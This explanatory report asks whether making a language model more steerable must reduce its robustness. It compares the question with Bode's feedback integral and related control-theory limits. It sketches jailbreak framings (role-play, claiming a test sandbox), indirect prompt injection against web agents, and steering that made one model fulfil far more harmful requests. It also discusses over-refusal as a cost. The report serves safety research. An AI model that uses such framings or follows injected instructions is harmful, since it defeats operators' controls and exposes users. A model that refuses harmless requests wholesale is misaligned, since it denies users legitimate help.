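# Does making a language model more steerable force a loss of robustness?

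## The question, its terms and what would count as a conservation law

A large language model is a program that takes in text and continues it, one word-fragment (or *token*) at a time. The company or developer that builds a product on such a model, its *operator*, has to be able to direct it, for example to keep a shopping assistant off politics or to make a coding tool return valid code. *Steerability* is how far and how reliably a permitted intervention changes the model's behaviour in the intended way. *Robustness* is how little the behaviour changes when somebody chooses an input in order to change it. The two may conflict, because a model that is easy for its operator to redirect may be easy for anyone to redirect. Control engineering has an unavoidable conflict of this kind. Bode's integral, a theorem about feedback, implies that a feedback loop which suppresses disturbances at some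 frequencies must amplify them at others. This report asks whether a similar constraint applies to language models.

A developer whose chatbot refuses harmless requests might nudge it towards compliance, using only harmless examples to build the nudge. Xiong, He and colleagues (2026) did this to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model from Meta, in *Steering Externalities*. The model's refusals of harmless requests fell from 2 percent to zero, but the share of harmful requests it fulfilled rose from 2 percent to 38.5 percent. Users can send such harmful requests through the ordinary text box, without access to the nudge.

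This result could reflect a conservation law, since safety fell as control increased. It could also reflect the limits of one crude method, which acted on harmful and harmless requests alike and which a better method might replace.

### Ways to steer a model and ways to attack it

Operators have three main ways to steer a model. One is the *system prompt*, instructions that the operator places before the user's message. Another is training, which changes the model's *weights*, the billions of numbers that determine how it computes. The third, *activation steering*, changes the model's internal state while it runs, without changing the prompt or the weights. At each layer, the model represents the text so far as a long list of numbers, a vector *h*. The operator adds a fixed vector *v*, so that *h* becomes *h* + α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. To find *v*, the operator typically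 compares the model's internal states on two sets of examples, such as compliant and refusing replies, and takes the direction that separates them.

A user can influence a model's output without getting the output they asked for. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) therefore defines steerability by the distance between the requested text and the text the model produces. Suppose a user wants a text rewritten so that it is harder to read and slightly longer. Reading difficulty and length are each scored from 0 to 1, so the original text, the requested text and the model's rewrite can be represented as points *z*₀, *z*\* and *ẑ*. The steering error is the straight-line distance ‖*ẑ* − *z*\*‖. Part of it is *miscalibration*, which means going too far or not far enough in the requested direction. The rest consists of *side effects*, which are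 movements at right angles to that direction, such as the text also becoming chattier. With four such scales, Llama-3.3-70B had a median error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking levels at random. In these terms, the compliant chatbot hit its target but had a severe side effect. It would have counted as a success under a measure that recorded only movement towards the target.

A *jailbreak* is an input that gets a model to do something it was trained not to do or that its operator forbids. The attacker might wrap the request in a role-play, or tell the model that it is running in a test sandbox where nothing can do damage. A *prompt injection* hides instructions in material that the model was only meant to read, such as a web page or an email, and the model follows them. This matters most for *agents*, models that act through tools such as a browser. An agent works from a running history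 that contains both the user's instructions and the contents of web pages, and according to *Who Pays the Price?* (2026), it has no reliable way to treat the first as instructions and the second as data. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, uses "prompt injection" more broadly, for any attack that exploits the joining of untrusted input to a more trusted party's prompt, and calls the hidden-text version *indirect*.

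The usual score for attacks is the *attack success rate*, the share of attempted harmful requests that the model fulfils. Another model often judges whether a request was fulfilled. The rate means very little unless the attack is also reported, because it depends on how strong the attack is. On an unmodified Llama-2-7B-Chat, Xiong and colleagues got 10 percent with one automated jailbreak method and 77 percent with another, though they tested the first on a much smaller set of requests.

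### Who is doing the steering

A trade-off between steerability and robustness can easily result from how the terms are defined. *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (2026) measured how strongly models endorse actions that limit people's rights, under prompts that favour either government power or individual rights. In a single sentence, the paper treats the distance between a model's answers under those two prompts as both its steerability and its susceptibility to manipulation by prompt. Both descriptions are fair, but if one number measures both, then by definition no model can become more steerable without becoming more manipulable, and the trade-off is not a finding about models.

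Hoscilowicz (2026), in *Steerability of Instrumental-Convergence Tendencies in LLMs*, divides steerability by who is doing the steering. *Authorized steerability* is the ability of builders and users to get the behaviour they intend. *Unauthorized steerability* is the ability of attackers to draw out behaviour that the builders disallow. Safety requires high authorized steerability, so that an instruction to stop or refuse takes effect, while security requires low unauthorized steerability. This distinction makes the conflict testable, because one can check whether raising authorized steerability also raises unauthorized steerability.

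Hoscilowicz hypothesizes that the gap between authorized and unauthorized steerability stays small. This creates a dilemma for builders of *open-weight* models, whose weights anyone can download, because an attacker can do any retraining that the builder can. Prompts pose a similar problem. Short suffixes moved Alibaba's Qwen3 models a long way in both the safe and the unsafe direction, and they work for anyone who types them. According to Hoscilowicz, the only widely used way to keep authorized steerability high and unauthorized steerability lower is to withhold the weights and offer the model through an interface that the provider controls and can monitor. Attackers can still try jailbreaks, but they cannot directly retrain the safeguards away.

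That remedy doesn't change the model. The gap depends on both the model and the system around it, so operators might have more room to change the gap than a theorem about models alone suggests, even if the theorem is true.

### What robustness can mean

People use the word for at least three properties, and the question has a different character for each.

Robustness most commonly means *refusing harmful requests*, such as a request for instructions to build a bomb, however cleverly someone asks. Jailbreak benchmarks mostly measure this kind of robustness.

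Another is *keeping the operator's instructions* when a user or a document says otherwise. These instructions may have nothing to do with harm. *Security Steerability is All You Need* (Hazan, Habler and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a weather assistant told not to offer travel advice. A user asks it for good tourist spots in Paris, given the weather, a case that no safety training covers. In a harsher test, the system prompt tells the model to reverse whatever text it receives. When the user types a question about the capital of Belgium, the only right answer is the question spelled backwards.

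Hazan and colleagues ran both kinds of test on 14 open models and compared the scores with resistance to ordinary jailbreaks. The correlations were 0.1 and −0.03. Gemma2-9B resisted jailbreaks rather poorly but followed its operator's rules well, while Llama3.2-1B did the opposite. With only 14 models, the 95 percent interval around 0.1 runs from roughly −0.45 to 0.6 by the standard formula, so a moderate link could still exist. The study does show that a good score on one test does not guarantee a good score on the other.

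This kind of robustness has little inherent conflict with steerability, because a model that sticks to its operator's instructions under pressure has high authorized steerability. Hazan and colleagues call this property "security steerability". A conflict could still arise, for instance if a model that follows system prompts more faithfully also follows injected text more faithfully, but the definitions don't require one.

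The remaining sense, *ignoring small perturbations*, comes from older work on classifiers. A model is robust in this sense if its output does not change under any change to the input smaller than a budget ε, as measured by a distance *d*. Typing "C4N Y0U SU66EST" for "can you suggest" is one such perturbation. *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, describes a trade-off between this property and accuracy, in which a model less sensitive to input variations captures fewer of the fine distinctions that full accuracy needs. The review also stresses that whether a model counts as robust depends heavily on *d* and ε.

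Robustness conflicts with steerability if *d* measures distance in characters. Adding "not" and a space to an instruction changes only four characters but should reverse what the model does. A model that ignored every four-character change would be robust but nearly impossible to direct by prompt. If *d* instead measured difference in meaning, the added "not" would be a large change and the odd spelling a tiny one, so a model could respond to the first and ignore the second. Such a *d* is hard to find, but that doesn't show that none exists.

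### Three claims, from strong to weak

"There is a trade-off between steerability and robustness" can mean any of these:

- **A strict conservation law.** Some total covers both properties, and no design can change it. Whatever a model gains in one place it loses in another.
- **A conditional frontier.** Under stated conditions there is a best attainable robustness for each level of steerability, and no design that meets the conditions does better.
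- **A correlation.** Among the methods and models that exist now, the more steerable ones tend to be less robust.

The strict law is a strong claim because it applies to bad designs as well as good ones. If the total of steerability and robustness never changes, no model can be both more steerable and more robust than a comparable model. A single design that improves both without a hidden loss elsewhere would refute the law. Experiments in which steering made a model easier to attack could not prove it, however many there were, because each tests a particular method. The law also covers methods that nobody has invented yet, so only a mathematical proof could establish it.

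A defender of the law can reply to a counterexample in two ways. The first is to say that the models weren't comparable. This can be a good reply, because Bode's theorem takes the system being controlled as given and lets only the controller vary. By analogy, a newer model with ten times the training that is both more steerable and more robust does not refute the law. A fair test holds the base model, the data and the computing fixed and changes only the means of control. The second reply is that the loss occurred in something the experimenters did not measure. This is also legitimate, provided the defender says beforehand which quantities belong to the total, because a law that gains a new term after every counterexample rules nothing out.

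The conditional frontier, unlike a strict law, allows a method to improve steerability and robustness together. Vassilev and colleagues explain the idea with the *Pareto front*, the set of designs where improving one property means giving up some of another, and use accuracy and adversarial robustness as their example. A design short of the front is inefficient, so a better design can improve both properties.

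Whether a trade-off is forced then depends on the conditions. *On the Fundamental Impossibility of Hallucination Control in Large Language Models* (2025) concerns another problem but has the right form: each of its theorems comes with a "switch", a condition without which nothing forces a trade-off. For steerability, an obvious candidate for the switch is a shared *control channel*, meaning that untrusted text reaches the model by the same route as the operator's instructions. To refute a frontier that rests on this condition, a design would have to keep the shared channel and still get past the frontier. A design that gives instructions a separate route falls outside the theorem's conditions, so it does not refute the theorem. Sometimes the only condition is "with present methods". Such a frontier is only the best result so far, and a new method may move it.

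Refuting a correlation takes a fair sample of methods or models in which the pattern is missing or reversed; a single counterexample is not enough. A real correlation is useful for choosing among current methods, but it gives no assurance about new ones. It may also have a mundane explanation, for example that most developers make models steerable by making them agreeable.

### Two ways to misread the numbers

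A model that barely responds to steering looks robust, because an attacker has nothing to undo. In *Steerable by Design*, Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026) steered several small models to include a given concept in their replies, then trained an attacker to add text that would remove it. A judge scored the concept's presence from 0 to 2. When the researchers steered Pythia-2.8B, an older open model, by simple prompting, the average score over 50 concepts was 0.44 before the attack and 0.51 after it. By this measure more than 100 percent of the steering survived, but only 6 of the 50 concepts had taken hold before the attack. On Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 39 concepts took hold with prompting, and the attacker broke 37 of them.

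A plot of the surviving share against the strength of steering would show a large trade-off between these two models, but part of it would come from how the share is calculated. Castillo and colleagues guard against this by counting broken concepts only among those the steering had established, and by giving absolute scores beside the shares.

Agents produce the same illusion. On *WASP*, a benchmark of prompt injections against web agents, attacks partly succeeded in up to 86 percent of cases, but the agents often failed to complete what the attacker wanted. *WASP* calls this "security by incompetence". *Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026), which reworks the WASP attacks, notes that an agent may "resist" an injection only because following it is too much work, and includes an attack that asks only for a click on a highlighted link. If a more capable agent completes the attacker's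 task, security appears to have fallen as ability rose, even though the agent is no more willing to follow injected instructions. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) applies a stricter standard, counting an attack as successful as soon as it diverts the agent from the user's task.

The opposite mistake is to conclude that nothing was lost when a third quantity has got worse. A model that refuses everything resists every jailbreak but is no help to users. Less extreme defences can also reduce helpfulness, cause *false refusals* (refusals of innocent requests) or take more computing time. Chang and colleagues found that they could reduce side effects by having a model write many versions and keeping the closest, which takes the extra computing time needed to generate them all. Defences can also require human attention. One of the agent designs in *Optimizing Agent Planning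 for Security and Autonomy* needed a person to approve every tool call on the WASP tasks, while another, Prudentia, stopped all the injections with no approvals and completed more tasks than the undefended agent. The difference between those two designs would be hard to appreciate without a count of approvals.

Such drawbacks can be real but temporary. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes filters that screen conversations with Anthropic's Claude models for jailbreaks. The filters raised refusals on a sample of real traffic by 0.38 percent and added 23.7 percent to the computing needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reported a system that refused 0.05 percent of production traffic, with a computing overhead of 3.5 percent measured relative to the previous generation. The baselines differ, so subtracting one set of figures from the other would not give a valid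 measure of improvement. Still, among the systems that the later paper compares, the one with the lowest overhead was also the most robust, which could not happen if each gain in safety required a fixed amount of extra computing.

The third quantity can also be robustness to an attack that nobody ran. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé (2026) steered models to stop refusing innocent requests, such as how to make a realistic prop knife for a play. They then checked whether general abilities survived, whether the models still refused openly harmful requests, and whether those refusals held under jailbreaks. The steered models largely passed the first two checks but were substantially more vulnerable to jailbreaks. A developer who stopped after two checks would have reported an improvement with no downside, which is why Vassilev and colleagues want the inventors of a defence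 to try to break it themselves and to report all the competing properties together.

Castillo and colleagues built a possible counterexample to the strict law, a model that can be steered strongly and holds up well against attacks on its text input. However, it scored 35.0 percent on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, while the Pythia model scored 38.6 percent. They attribute their model's slightly weaker benchmark results to training on the same data nearly ten times. If they are right, a larger dataset would remove the loss and make the counterexample cleaner. But if the control mechanism causes the loss, a defender of the law could argue that general capability is the term missing from it.

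## What Bode's theorem says about feedback systems

Control engineering has a strict conservation law with a mathematical proof. Hendrik Bode published it in a 1945 book on feedback amplifiers, and engineers have since applied it to aircraft and many other systems. The analogy with language models depends on which quantity the theorem holds constant.

### The feedback loop

A feedback system measures its own output and uses the measurement to correct it. In a car's cruise control, the driver sets a speed *r*, a sensor measures the actual speed *y*, and the controller opens the throttle in proportion to the shortfall. Engineers call the controlled object, here the car, the *plant*. The control is less accurate when hills and wind change the speed by some amount *d*, the *disturbance*, or when the sensor misreads the speed by some amount *n*, the *noise*.

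Let *L* be the *loop gain*, the factor by which controller and plant together multiply the measured shortfall. Then

*y* = *L*(*r* − *n* − *y*) + *d*

and solving for *y* gives

*y* = *Tr* − *Tn* + *Sd*, with *S* = 1/(1 + *L*) and *T* = *L*/(1 + *L*).

*S* is the *sensitivity function*, the share of a disturbance that remains after the feedback acts. *T*, the *complementary sensitivity*, is the share of the command that reaches the output. For any controller, *S* + *T* = 1. With *L* = 9, a tenth of the hill's effect remains and the car achieves nine tenths of the speed change the driver asked for, but nine tenths of any sensor error is also passed on to the car's speed.

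Even a large *L* cannot remove disturbances altogether, because corrections arrive late. To account for this, engineers treat each signal as a sum of sine waves and look at each frequency ω separately, measured in radians per second (6.28 rad/s is one cycle per second). At each frequency, *L* is a complex number whose size gives the strength of the correction and whose angle gives its lateness as a fraction of a cycle. A one-second lag hardly matters on a hill that takes a minute to climb. With a faster disturbance, the same lag can put the correction half a cycle behind, so that it pushes in the same direction as the disturbance. If that correction is half as strong as the error, then *L* = −0.5 and *S* = 2, which means the feedback doubles the disturbance. As *L* approaches −1, *S* grows without limit and the system becomes unstable.

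### Bode's integral

Bode's theorem adds up the logarithm of the sensitivity over all frequencies:

∫₀^∞ ln|*S*(*j*ω)| dω = π Σ Re(*p*ᵢ)

Here *j* is the square root of −1, and the *p*ᵢ are the *unstable poles* of the loop. An unstable pole at *p* means that, without feedback, a small deviation grows like *e*^(*pt*). A pencil balanced on its point has such a pole, unlike a hanging pendulum. If there are no unstable poles, the total is zero. The logarithm is negative where feedback shrinks disturbances and positive where it enlarges them. So if feedback halves disturbances in one band, it must enlarge them elsewhere, for example by doubling them in an equally wide band.

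Csete and Doyle (2002), in *Reverse Engineering of Biological Complexity*, explain the theorem to biologists with a very small loop. An actuator accumulates corrections at a rate set by its gain *g*, and a controller feeds the output back to it through a simple filter. With the constants they use, *L* = 0.01*g*/(*s*(*s* + 0.1)), where *s* stands for *j*ω. Their equations give these values as *g* increases:

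| Gain *g* | Share of a slow disturbance (ω = 0.01) that remains | Largest amplification at any frequency |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 75% | 1.07 times |
| 1 | 10% | 1.47 times |
| 10 | 1% | 3.35 times |

Raising the gain a hundredfold nearly eliminates slow disturbances and makes the system respond faster, but a disturbance at the wrong frequency now makes it oscillate strongly. The areas below and above zero are equal in all three rows. Csete and Doyle define fragility as ln|*S*| and call this balance "conservation of fragility". They see the designer's job as putting the fragility where it is tolerable and where uncertainty is small.

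### Why the total stays the same

The usual proof integrates ln *S* around a contour in the complex plane. *Fundamental Limitations in Filtering and Control* (Seron, Braslavsky and Goodwin, 1997) gives this proof in full. *Bode's Sensitivity Integral Constraints* (Emami-Naeini and de Roover, 2019) gives a more elementary proof that also makes the theorem's conditions easier to understand.

If we write the loop gain as a ratio of two polynomials, *L* = *N*/*D*, the roots of *D* are the system's poles without feedback. Since *S* = 1/(1 + *L*) = *D*/(*D* + *N*), the roots of *D* + *N* are the poles with feedback. So |*S*| at frequency ω is the product of the distances from *j*ω to the old poles, divided by the product of the distances to the new ones. To integrate log |*S*| over all frequencies, we can pair each old pole with a new one. Each pair contributes (π/2)(*a* − *b*), where *a* is the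 old pole's distance from the imaginary axis and *b* is the new pole's.

The total therefore depends only on how far feedback moves the poles overall. In a polynomial of degree *n*, the second coefficient determines the sum of the roots. If *N* has degree *n* − 2 or less, adding it to *D* does not change that coefficient. The controller can move individual poles freely, but if it moves one to the left, others must move to the right by the same total amount. For a stable plant, the distances cancel and the total is zero. An unstable pole at *p* lies to the right of the imaginary axis, so its distance counts as +*p*, but it would have to count as −*p* for the distances to cancel. The difference of 2*p*, multiplied by π/2, gives the π*p* in the theorem.

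In Csete and Doyle's loop, the poles with feedback are the roots of *s*² + 0.1*s* + 0.01*g*. The gain *g* appears only in the last term, so the roots always add up to −0.1.

### Conditions and exceptions

The proof assumes that the system is linear, that its behaviour doesn't change over time and that it is stable once the feedback is on. It also assumes that the degree of *N* is at least two less than the degree of *D*, which means the loop's response falls off at least as fast as 1/ω² at high frequencies.

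Csete and Doyle say in their main text that the result holds for arbitrary control systems, but they add in an endnote that in relatively rare circumstances the equality becomes an inequality. The total can then be larger than the formula gives, which is worse for the designer, and they concede that the constraint is no longer a pure conservation law. Other exceptions favour the designer.

The simplest example is a loop whose response falls off only as 1/ω, such as *L* = 9/(*s* + 1). Its sensitivity, *S* = (*s* + 1)/(*s* + 10), is smaller than 1 at every frequency. Seron and colleagues use a loop of this form to show that feedback need not amplify disturbances at any frequency. The general formula has an extra term, −(π/2) times the limit of *sL*(*s*) as *s* grows, which makes the integral of ln |*S*| over frequency about −14 in this example. The correction in this loop never lags by more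 than a quarter of a cycle, so it never reinforces the disturbance.

In *The Waterbed Effect on Quasiperiodic Disturbance Observer*, Muramatsu (2025) gets a negative total in a more practical setting. The controller uses time delays to cancel disturbances that nearly repeat, as many do in machinery. Its loop gain isn't a ratio of polynomials, so the classical theorem doesn't cover it, and Muramatsu proved a new version. With one choice of settings, the total is −157. That value matches the extra term in the general formula, so the negative total seems to come from the same slow fall-off as in the simple loop, not from the delays alone. A negative total doesn't rule out amplification. When Muramatsu set one filter's cutoff too low, amplification returned at some frequencies even though the total stayed negative.

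Engineers cannot simply avoid the theorem, because a real loop contains a sensor, a computer and an actuator as well as the plant, and each adds lag at high frequencies. The loops it does not cover are mostly idealizations or special cases, but they show that the conservation depends on the theorem's conditions and is not a property of all feedback.

With several inputs and outputs, *S* becomes a matrix, and the theorem constrains its determinant. Lavretsky and Wise, in *Bode's Integral Theorem and Flight Control*, give a version of this kind that drops the condition on fall-off, and the total again equals a difference between the poles before and after feedback. A system can be robust as measured by this total and still be very fragile in one direction. In one of Emami-Naeini and de Roover's examples, the determinant is below 1 at every frequency, but their matrix implies that a disturbance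 in the first channel at about 2.8 rad/s comes out of that channel nearly nine times as large.

In practice, linearity is the condition that matters most, because every actuator has limits. Gunter Stein, a control engineer at Honeywell, stressed this in his lecture *Respect the Unstable* (Stein, 1989). The printed version (Stein, 2003) simulates an unstable aircraft that follows small commands. When the commands get slightly too large, the control surfaces reach their maximum speed and the aircraft diverges. Media reports blamed a similar effect for the crash of a Saab Gripen prototype in February 1989. Researchers have proved nonlinear and information-theoretic relatives of Bode's theorem, but the formula above applies only while a system behaves linearly.

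### From a fixed total to a dangerous peak

A fixed total doesn't by itself make a system fragile, because the designer could in theory spread the amplification so thinly over very high frequencies that it would be unnoticeable. Stein compares the designer to a ditch digger, who can move dirt around but never get rid of it. He argues that spreading the amplification this thinly fails in practice because the loop would have to behave exactly as designed over a huge range of frequencies. Real hardware becomes unpredictable above some frequency, which he calls the *available bandwidth*, so the designer has to fit both the reduction and the amplification below it.

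Suppose a stable system must suppress disturbances tenfold at all frequencies up to 1 rad/s. If the available bandwidth is 10 rad/s, the designer can spread the amplification evenly over the remaining 9 rad/s, and disturbances there grow by 29 percent. If the available bandwidth is 2 rad/s, only 1 rad/s remains, and disturbances there grow tenfold.

Stein's main example is the X-29, an experimental aircraft with forward-swept wings that made 374 test flights between 1984 and 1992. In some subsonic flight conditions it had an unstable pole as large as 6 rad/s, so without automatic control a small pitching motion would double in size roughly every 0.12 seconds. Several design teams tried to give the aircraft the safety margins that military specifications required. They all failed and argued for years about who was making a mistake.

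Stein's estimate, as Grauer, in *Bounds on Robustness Limitations for Unstable Aircraft Using the Bode Sensitivity Integral*, restates it, replaces the true sensitivity curve with three straight pieces. Sensitivity rises in proportion to frequency up to Ω₁, the frequency up to which the aircraft should perform well. It then stays at a peak value *M* up to the available bandwidth Ωₐ, and beyond that it equals 1. Putting this shape into Bode's integral gives

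Ω₁(ln *M* − 1) + (Ωₐ − Ω₁) ln *M* = π*p*

and therefore

*M* = exp[(π*p* + Ω₁)/Ωₐ].

With *p* = 6, Ω₁ = 3 and Ωₐ = 40, the peak is about 1.73. Requiring good performance up to 10 rad/s raises it to about 2.06. A stable aircraft with the same bandwidth and Ω₁ = 3 would have a peak of 1.08, so the instability causes nearly all of the difficulty.

Engineers measure this danger by the *phase margin*, the extra delay, in degrees of a cycle, that the loop can absorb before it becomes unstable. A peak of *M* guarantees a phase margin of at least 2 arcsin(1/(2*M*)). For the X-29 this guaranteed minimum is about 34 degrees, but the specification required 45. To guarantee 45 degrees by this formula, the aircraft would have needed an available bandwidth of about 82 rad/s, twice what Stein thought it had.

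The 34 degrees is a guaranteed minimum, and a loop's actual margin can be larger. One of the X-29 models that Grauer examined had a peak of 2.7, which guarantees only 21 degrees, but its actual margin was 35. So the calculation shows that 45 degrees would be hard to reach, but doesn't prove it impossible. Two other results support this conclusion. Stein built a realizable loop close to the ideal shape and got 35 degrees. Seron and colleagues present a separate argument, based on another of Bode's theorems and an assumed slope for the loop gain, that the maximum for one flight condition is 33 degrees. The authorities eventually relaxed the specification, and the aircraft flew.

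Grauer also found that Stein's figure of 40 rad/s for the available bandwidth was right, but his explanation was wrong. Stein attributed the limit to the bending of the airframe and the sampling rate of the flight computer. In NASA's documents, the first bending modes are at about 70 rad/s, and the computer was fast enough not to limit the bandwidth. The limit came from a slow actuator, with a pole at 20.2 rad/s, and from the part of the control law that compensated for it. In one model, the available bandwidth was about 25 rad/s with the basic loop, fell to 16 rad/s when Grauer added the sensor and filters, and rose to 40 rad/s with the compensation.

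Stein described available bandwidth as a constraint that the hardware imposes before design begins, but Grauer's figures show that a better control law can extend it. In all three versions of the loop, the integral was 9.5872, which is π times the model's unstable pole, as Bode's theorem requires. The peak rose and then fell across those versions, and good design made the aircraft safer even though the integral stayed the same.

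Grauer is cautious about using the estimate for new aircraft. For NASA's X-59, a quiet supersonic jet about half as unstable as the X-29, a bandwidth estimated from the hardware made the sensitivity peaks look lower than they were. The margins engineers calculated directly from detailed models were still acceptable. Grauer concludes that Stein's method gives useful insight but is too imprecise to set design limits.

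### Changing the equipment

Csete and Doyle remark that more complex control schemes can ease the constraint without eliminating it. Extra sensors and actuators give the designer more ways to distribute the fragility. Changing the equipment can sometimes do much more, because the limits in this field apply to a given plant and its instruments.

Seron and colleagues give the example of a pendulum balanced upright on a moving cart. In principle, one can work out the pendulum's angle from the cart's position alone, but a theorem related to Bode's shows that any method of doing so must amplify errors about fiftyfold at some frequency. A 1 percent input error can therefore become a 50 percent error in the angle. The solution is to install a sensor that measures the angle directly.

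You can feel a version of this when balancing a stick on your hand. *Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing* (Leong and Doyle, 2016) derives a minimum for the worst-case amplification of visual errors, which depends on the stick's length, the person's reaction delay and the point on the stick where the person looks. For a light stick 1.5 metres long and a delay of 0.3 seconds, the minimum is about 2.6 if the person looks at least two-thirds of the way up. With the same stick and delay, it is about 15 if the person looks one-third of the way up.

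A proof that no controller can do better therefore applies only to a particular plant with particular measurements. Even if the proof is correct, an engineer who is free to change what the system measures may easily do better.

### What trades against what

Bode's theorem describes a tradeoff between a feedback system's sensitivity to disturbances at one frequency and its sensitivity to disturbances at another. The system's response to commands doesn't appear in the integral, so the theorem doesn't imply that a system that follows commands more closely must be more fragile.

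At any single frequency, command following and disturbance resistance improve together. Raising *L* from 9 to 99 raises *T* from 0.9 to 0.99, so the output follows the command more closely, and cuts *S* from 0.1 to 0.01, so disturbances matter less. High gain also protects against changes in the plant. If wear cuts a loop gain of 9 by a fifth, the response to commands falls by only about 2.4 percent. In this report's terms, higher gain improves both steerability and two kinds of robustness.

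Control engineers speak of a compromise between performance and robustness, and Grauer uses those words about Bode's integral. By robustness they mean the margin against instability, which shrinks as aggressive control raises the peak of *S*. But "performance" here includes resisting disturbances, so the compromise is not between obedience and resistance to outside influence.

Sensor noise is a closer analogy to an attack. In the equation *y* = *Tr* − *Tn* + *Sd*, the command and the noise have the same factor *T*, apart from the sign. Somebody who can falsify the sensor reading can therefore move the output exactly as far as somebody who sets the command, and any increase in *T* helps both equally. This conflict between authorized and unauthorized control is real, but it comes from the subtraction at the start of the loop, not from Bode's integral. The controller receives only the difference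 between the command and the measurement.

Engineers have a standard remedy, which goes back to the control theorist Isaac Horowitz in 1963. They give the controller the command and the measurement separately, and put a filter *F* on the command before it enters the loop. The output becomes

*y* = *TFr* − *Tn* + *Sd*.

They call this a *two-degree-of-freedom* design. In *Requirements*, Bernhardsson and Åström recommend first choosing the feedback to deal with disturbances, noise and changes in the plant, then choosing *F* to give the right response to commands. They point out that a controller that receives only the error doesn't allow this separation. Since *F* is outside the loop, it changes neither *S* nor *T*, and Bode's integral is unchanged.

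At a frequency where sensor noise is a serious problem, *L* = 9 lets nine tenths of the noise reach the output. A designer could lower *L* to 0.25, so that *T* = 0.2 and only a fifth of the noise gets through. Setting *F* = 5 would then restore the full response to commands, making it slightly better than it was with *L* = 9.

But *S* has risen from 0.1 to 0.8, so the loop removes little of any disturbance at that frequency and corrects less for changes in the plant. If the loop gain again drops by a fifth, the response to commands falls by about 17 percent instead of 2.4 percent. The filter doesn't measure anything, so it depends on the designer's knowledge of the plant.

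The filter can also remove limits that look fundamental in the simpler design. Seron and colleagues prove that if an unstable plant receives a sudden change of command through an ordinary error loop, the output must overshoot its target. For a pole at 6 rad/s and a rise time of 0.1 seconds, the overshoot is at least 45 percent with any controller. The proof assumes that the sudden change enters the loop unfiltered. If a filter smooths the command first, the result no longer applies, and the designer can avoid the overshoot.

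Two-degree-of-freedom design depends on keeping interference out of the command input. Any interference that enters with the command also passes through *F*, which multiplies it by five in the example above. The design separates operators from intruders only if they use different inputs, but a language model usually reads its instructions and a stranger's web page as one stream of text.

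## Whether the theorem extends to language models

Bode's theorem covers linear systems, and a language model is strongly nonlinear. Control theorists have also proved versions that allow any controller, including a neural network, but those versions keep other conditions that a language model mostly fails to meet.

### Replacing frequency with randomness

A language model works in steps, so the relevant form of the theorem is the discrete-time one, which Emami-Naeini and de Roover derive in a companion paper. If corrections take at least one step to go round the loop, then

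(1/2π) ∫ log₂|*S*(ω)| dω = Σ log₂|*p*ᵢ|

with the integral running from −π to π. The unstable poles *p*ᵢ are now those larger than 1 in size, because a deviation gets multiplied by *p* at every step. Frequencies stop at π, which describes a signal that changes sign at each step, so the designer can't spread the amplification over an unlimited range.

*Fundamental Limits of Controlled Stochastic Dynamical Systems* (2020) recounts how Zang and Iglesias extended this formula to nonlinear systems in 2003 by reinterpreting it in terms of information. The key quantity is *differential entropy*, a measure of how spread out a random number is. If *x* has probability density *f*, its entropy is *h*(*x*) = −∫ *f* log₂ *f* d*x*. A number spread evenly over an interval of width *w* has entropy log₂ *w*, so doubling the width adds one bit.

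Martins and Dahleh (2008), in *Feedback Control in the Presence of Noisy Channels*, prove that feedback cannot reduce the entropy that disturbances put into a loop, only move it around in time or frequency. They call this a conservation law. In the simplest case, which Martins (2006) sets out in *An Information Theoretic Viewpoint to Performance Bounds of Feedback Systems*, the error at step *k* is *e*ₖ = *d*ₖ + *u*ₖ, where *d*ₖ is the disturbance and *u*ₖ is a correction that the controller computed from earlier errors. Anyone who knows the earlier disturbances can work out *u*ₖ exactly. Adding a known number to a random one shifts the random number's distribution without narrowing it. So the part of *d*ₖ that earlier disturbances don't predict reaches *e*ₖ with its spread unchanged, whatever the controller does.

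An unstable linear plant makes things worse, because the loop also has to carry information about the plant's unknown starting state. Martins gives the result as

*h*∞(*e*) ≥ *h*∞(*d*) + Σ log₂|*p*ᵢ|

where *h*∞ is the entropy per step. The controller can be any function of past measurements. *Stationary and Ergodic Properties of Stochastic Non-Linear Systems Controlled over Communication Channels* (2015) extends the approach to a class of nonlinear plants and recovers Bode's formula in the linear case.

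Something gets lost on the way back from entropy to frequency, though. Fang (2014), in *Three laws of feedback systems*, shows what it is. Let Φ_*y*(ω) and Φ_*d*(ω) be the power of the output and of the disturbance at each frequency, so that the square root of their ratio plays the part of |*S*|. Then

(1/2π) ∫ log₂ √(Φ_*y*/Φ_*d*) dω ≥ −*J*∞(*d*).

*J*∞(*d*) measures how far the disturbance's entropy is below that of Gaussian (bell-curve) noise with the same power at each frequency. It is zero for Gaussian noise, so the total cannot be negative in that case. The total may be negative for any other disturbance, so a nonlinear controller may be able to do better than Bode's limit.

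A nonlinear controller may do much better than a linear one. Suppose each disturbance follows from the last by the rule *d* → 4*d*(1 − *d*), starting somewhere between 0 and 1. Once we subtract the average, this sequence has equal power at every frequency, like white noise, so a linear controller can do nothing useful with it. But a controller that knows the rule can predict every value and cancel it. Jailbreaks are much more like this sequence than like Gaussian noise, because people write them to a plan.

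### A limit that covers every controller

Fang and Zhu (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Performance Limitations of Feedback Control*, drop frequency altogether and bound the size of the error. For any *p* ≥ 1,

(E|*e*ₖ|^*p*)^(1/*p*) ≥ 2^*h*(*d*ₖ | *d*₀, …, *d*ₖ₋₁) / [2 Γ((*p*+1)/*p*) · (2.718…*p*)^(1/*p*)].

The left side is the typical size of the error at step *k*, where E is the average over chance. Setting *p* = 2 gives the root-mean-square error, and letting *p* grow without limit gives the largest error that can occur. (This *p* is unrelated to the poles.) The exponent on the right is the entropy of the current disturbance given all the earlier ones. The denominator only converts bits back into a size. It contains the gamma function Γ, which extends factorials to fractions, and is about 4.13 for *p* = 2 and 2 for the largest error.

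For example, suppose each disturbance is 0.9 times the previous one plus fresh Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 1. Without a controller, the disturbance has a standard deviation of about 2.29. A good controller can predict the carried-over part and cancel it, which removes 81 percent of the variance. No controller can predict the fresh noise, so none can get the root-mean-square error below 1.

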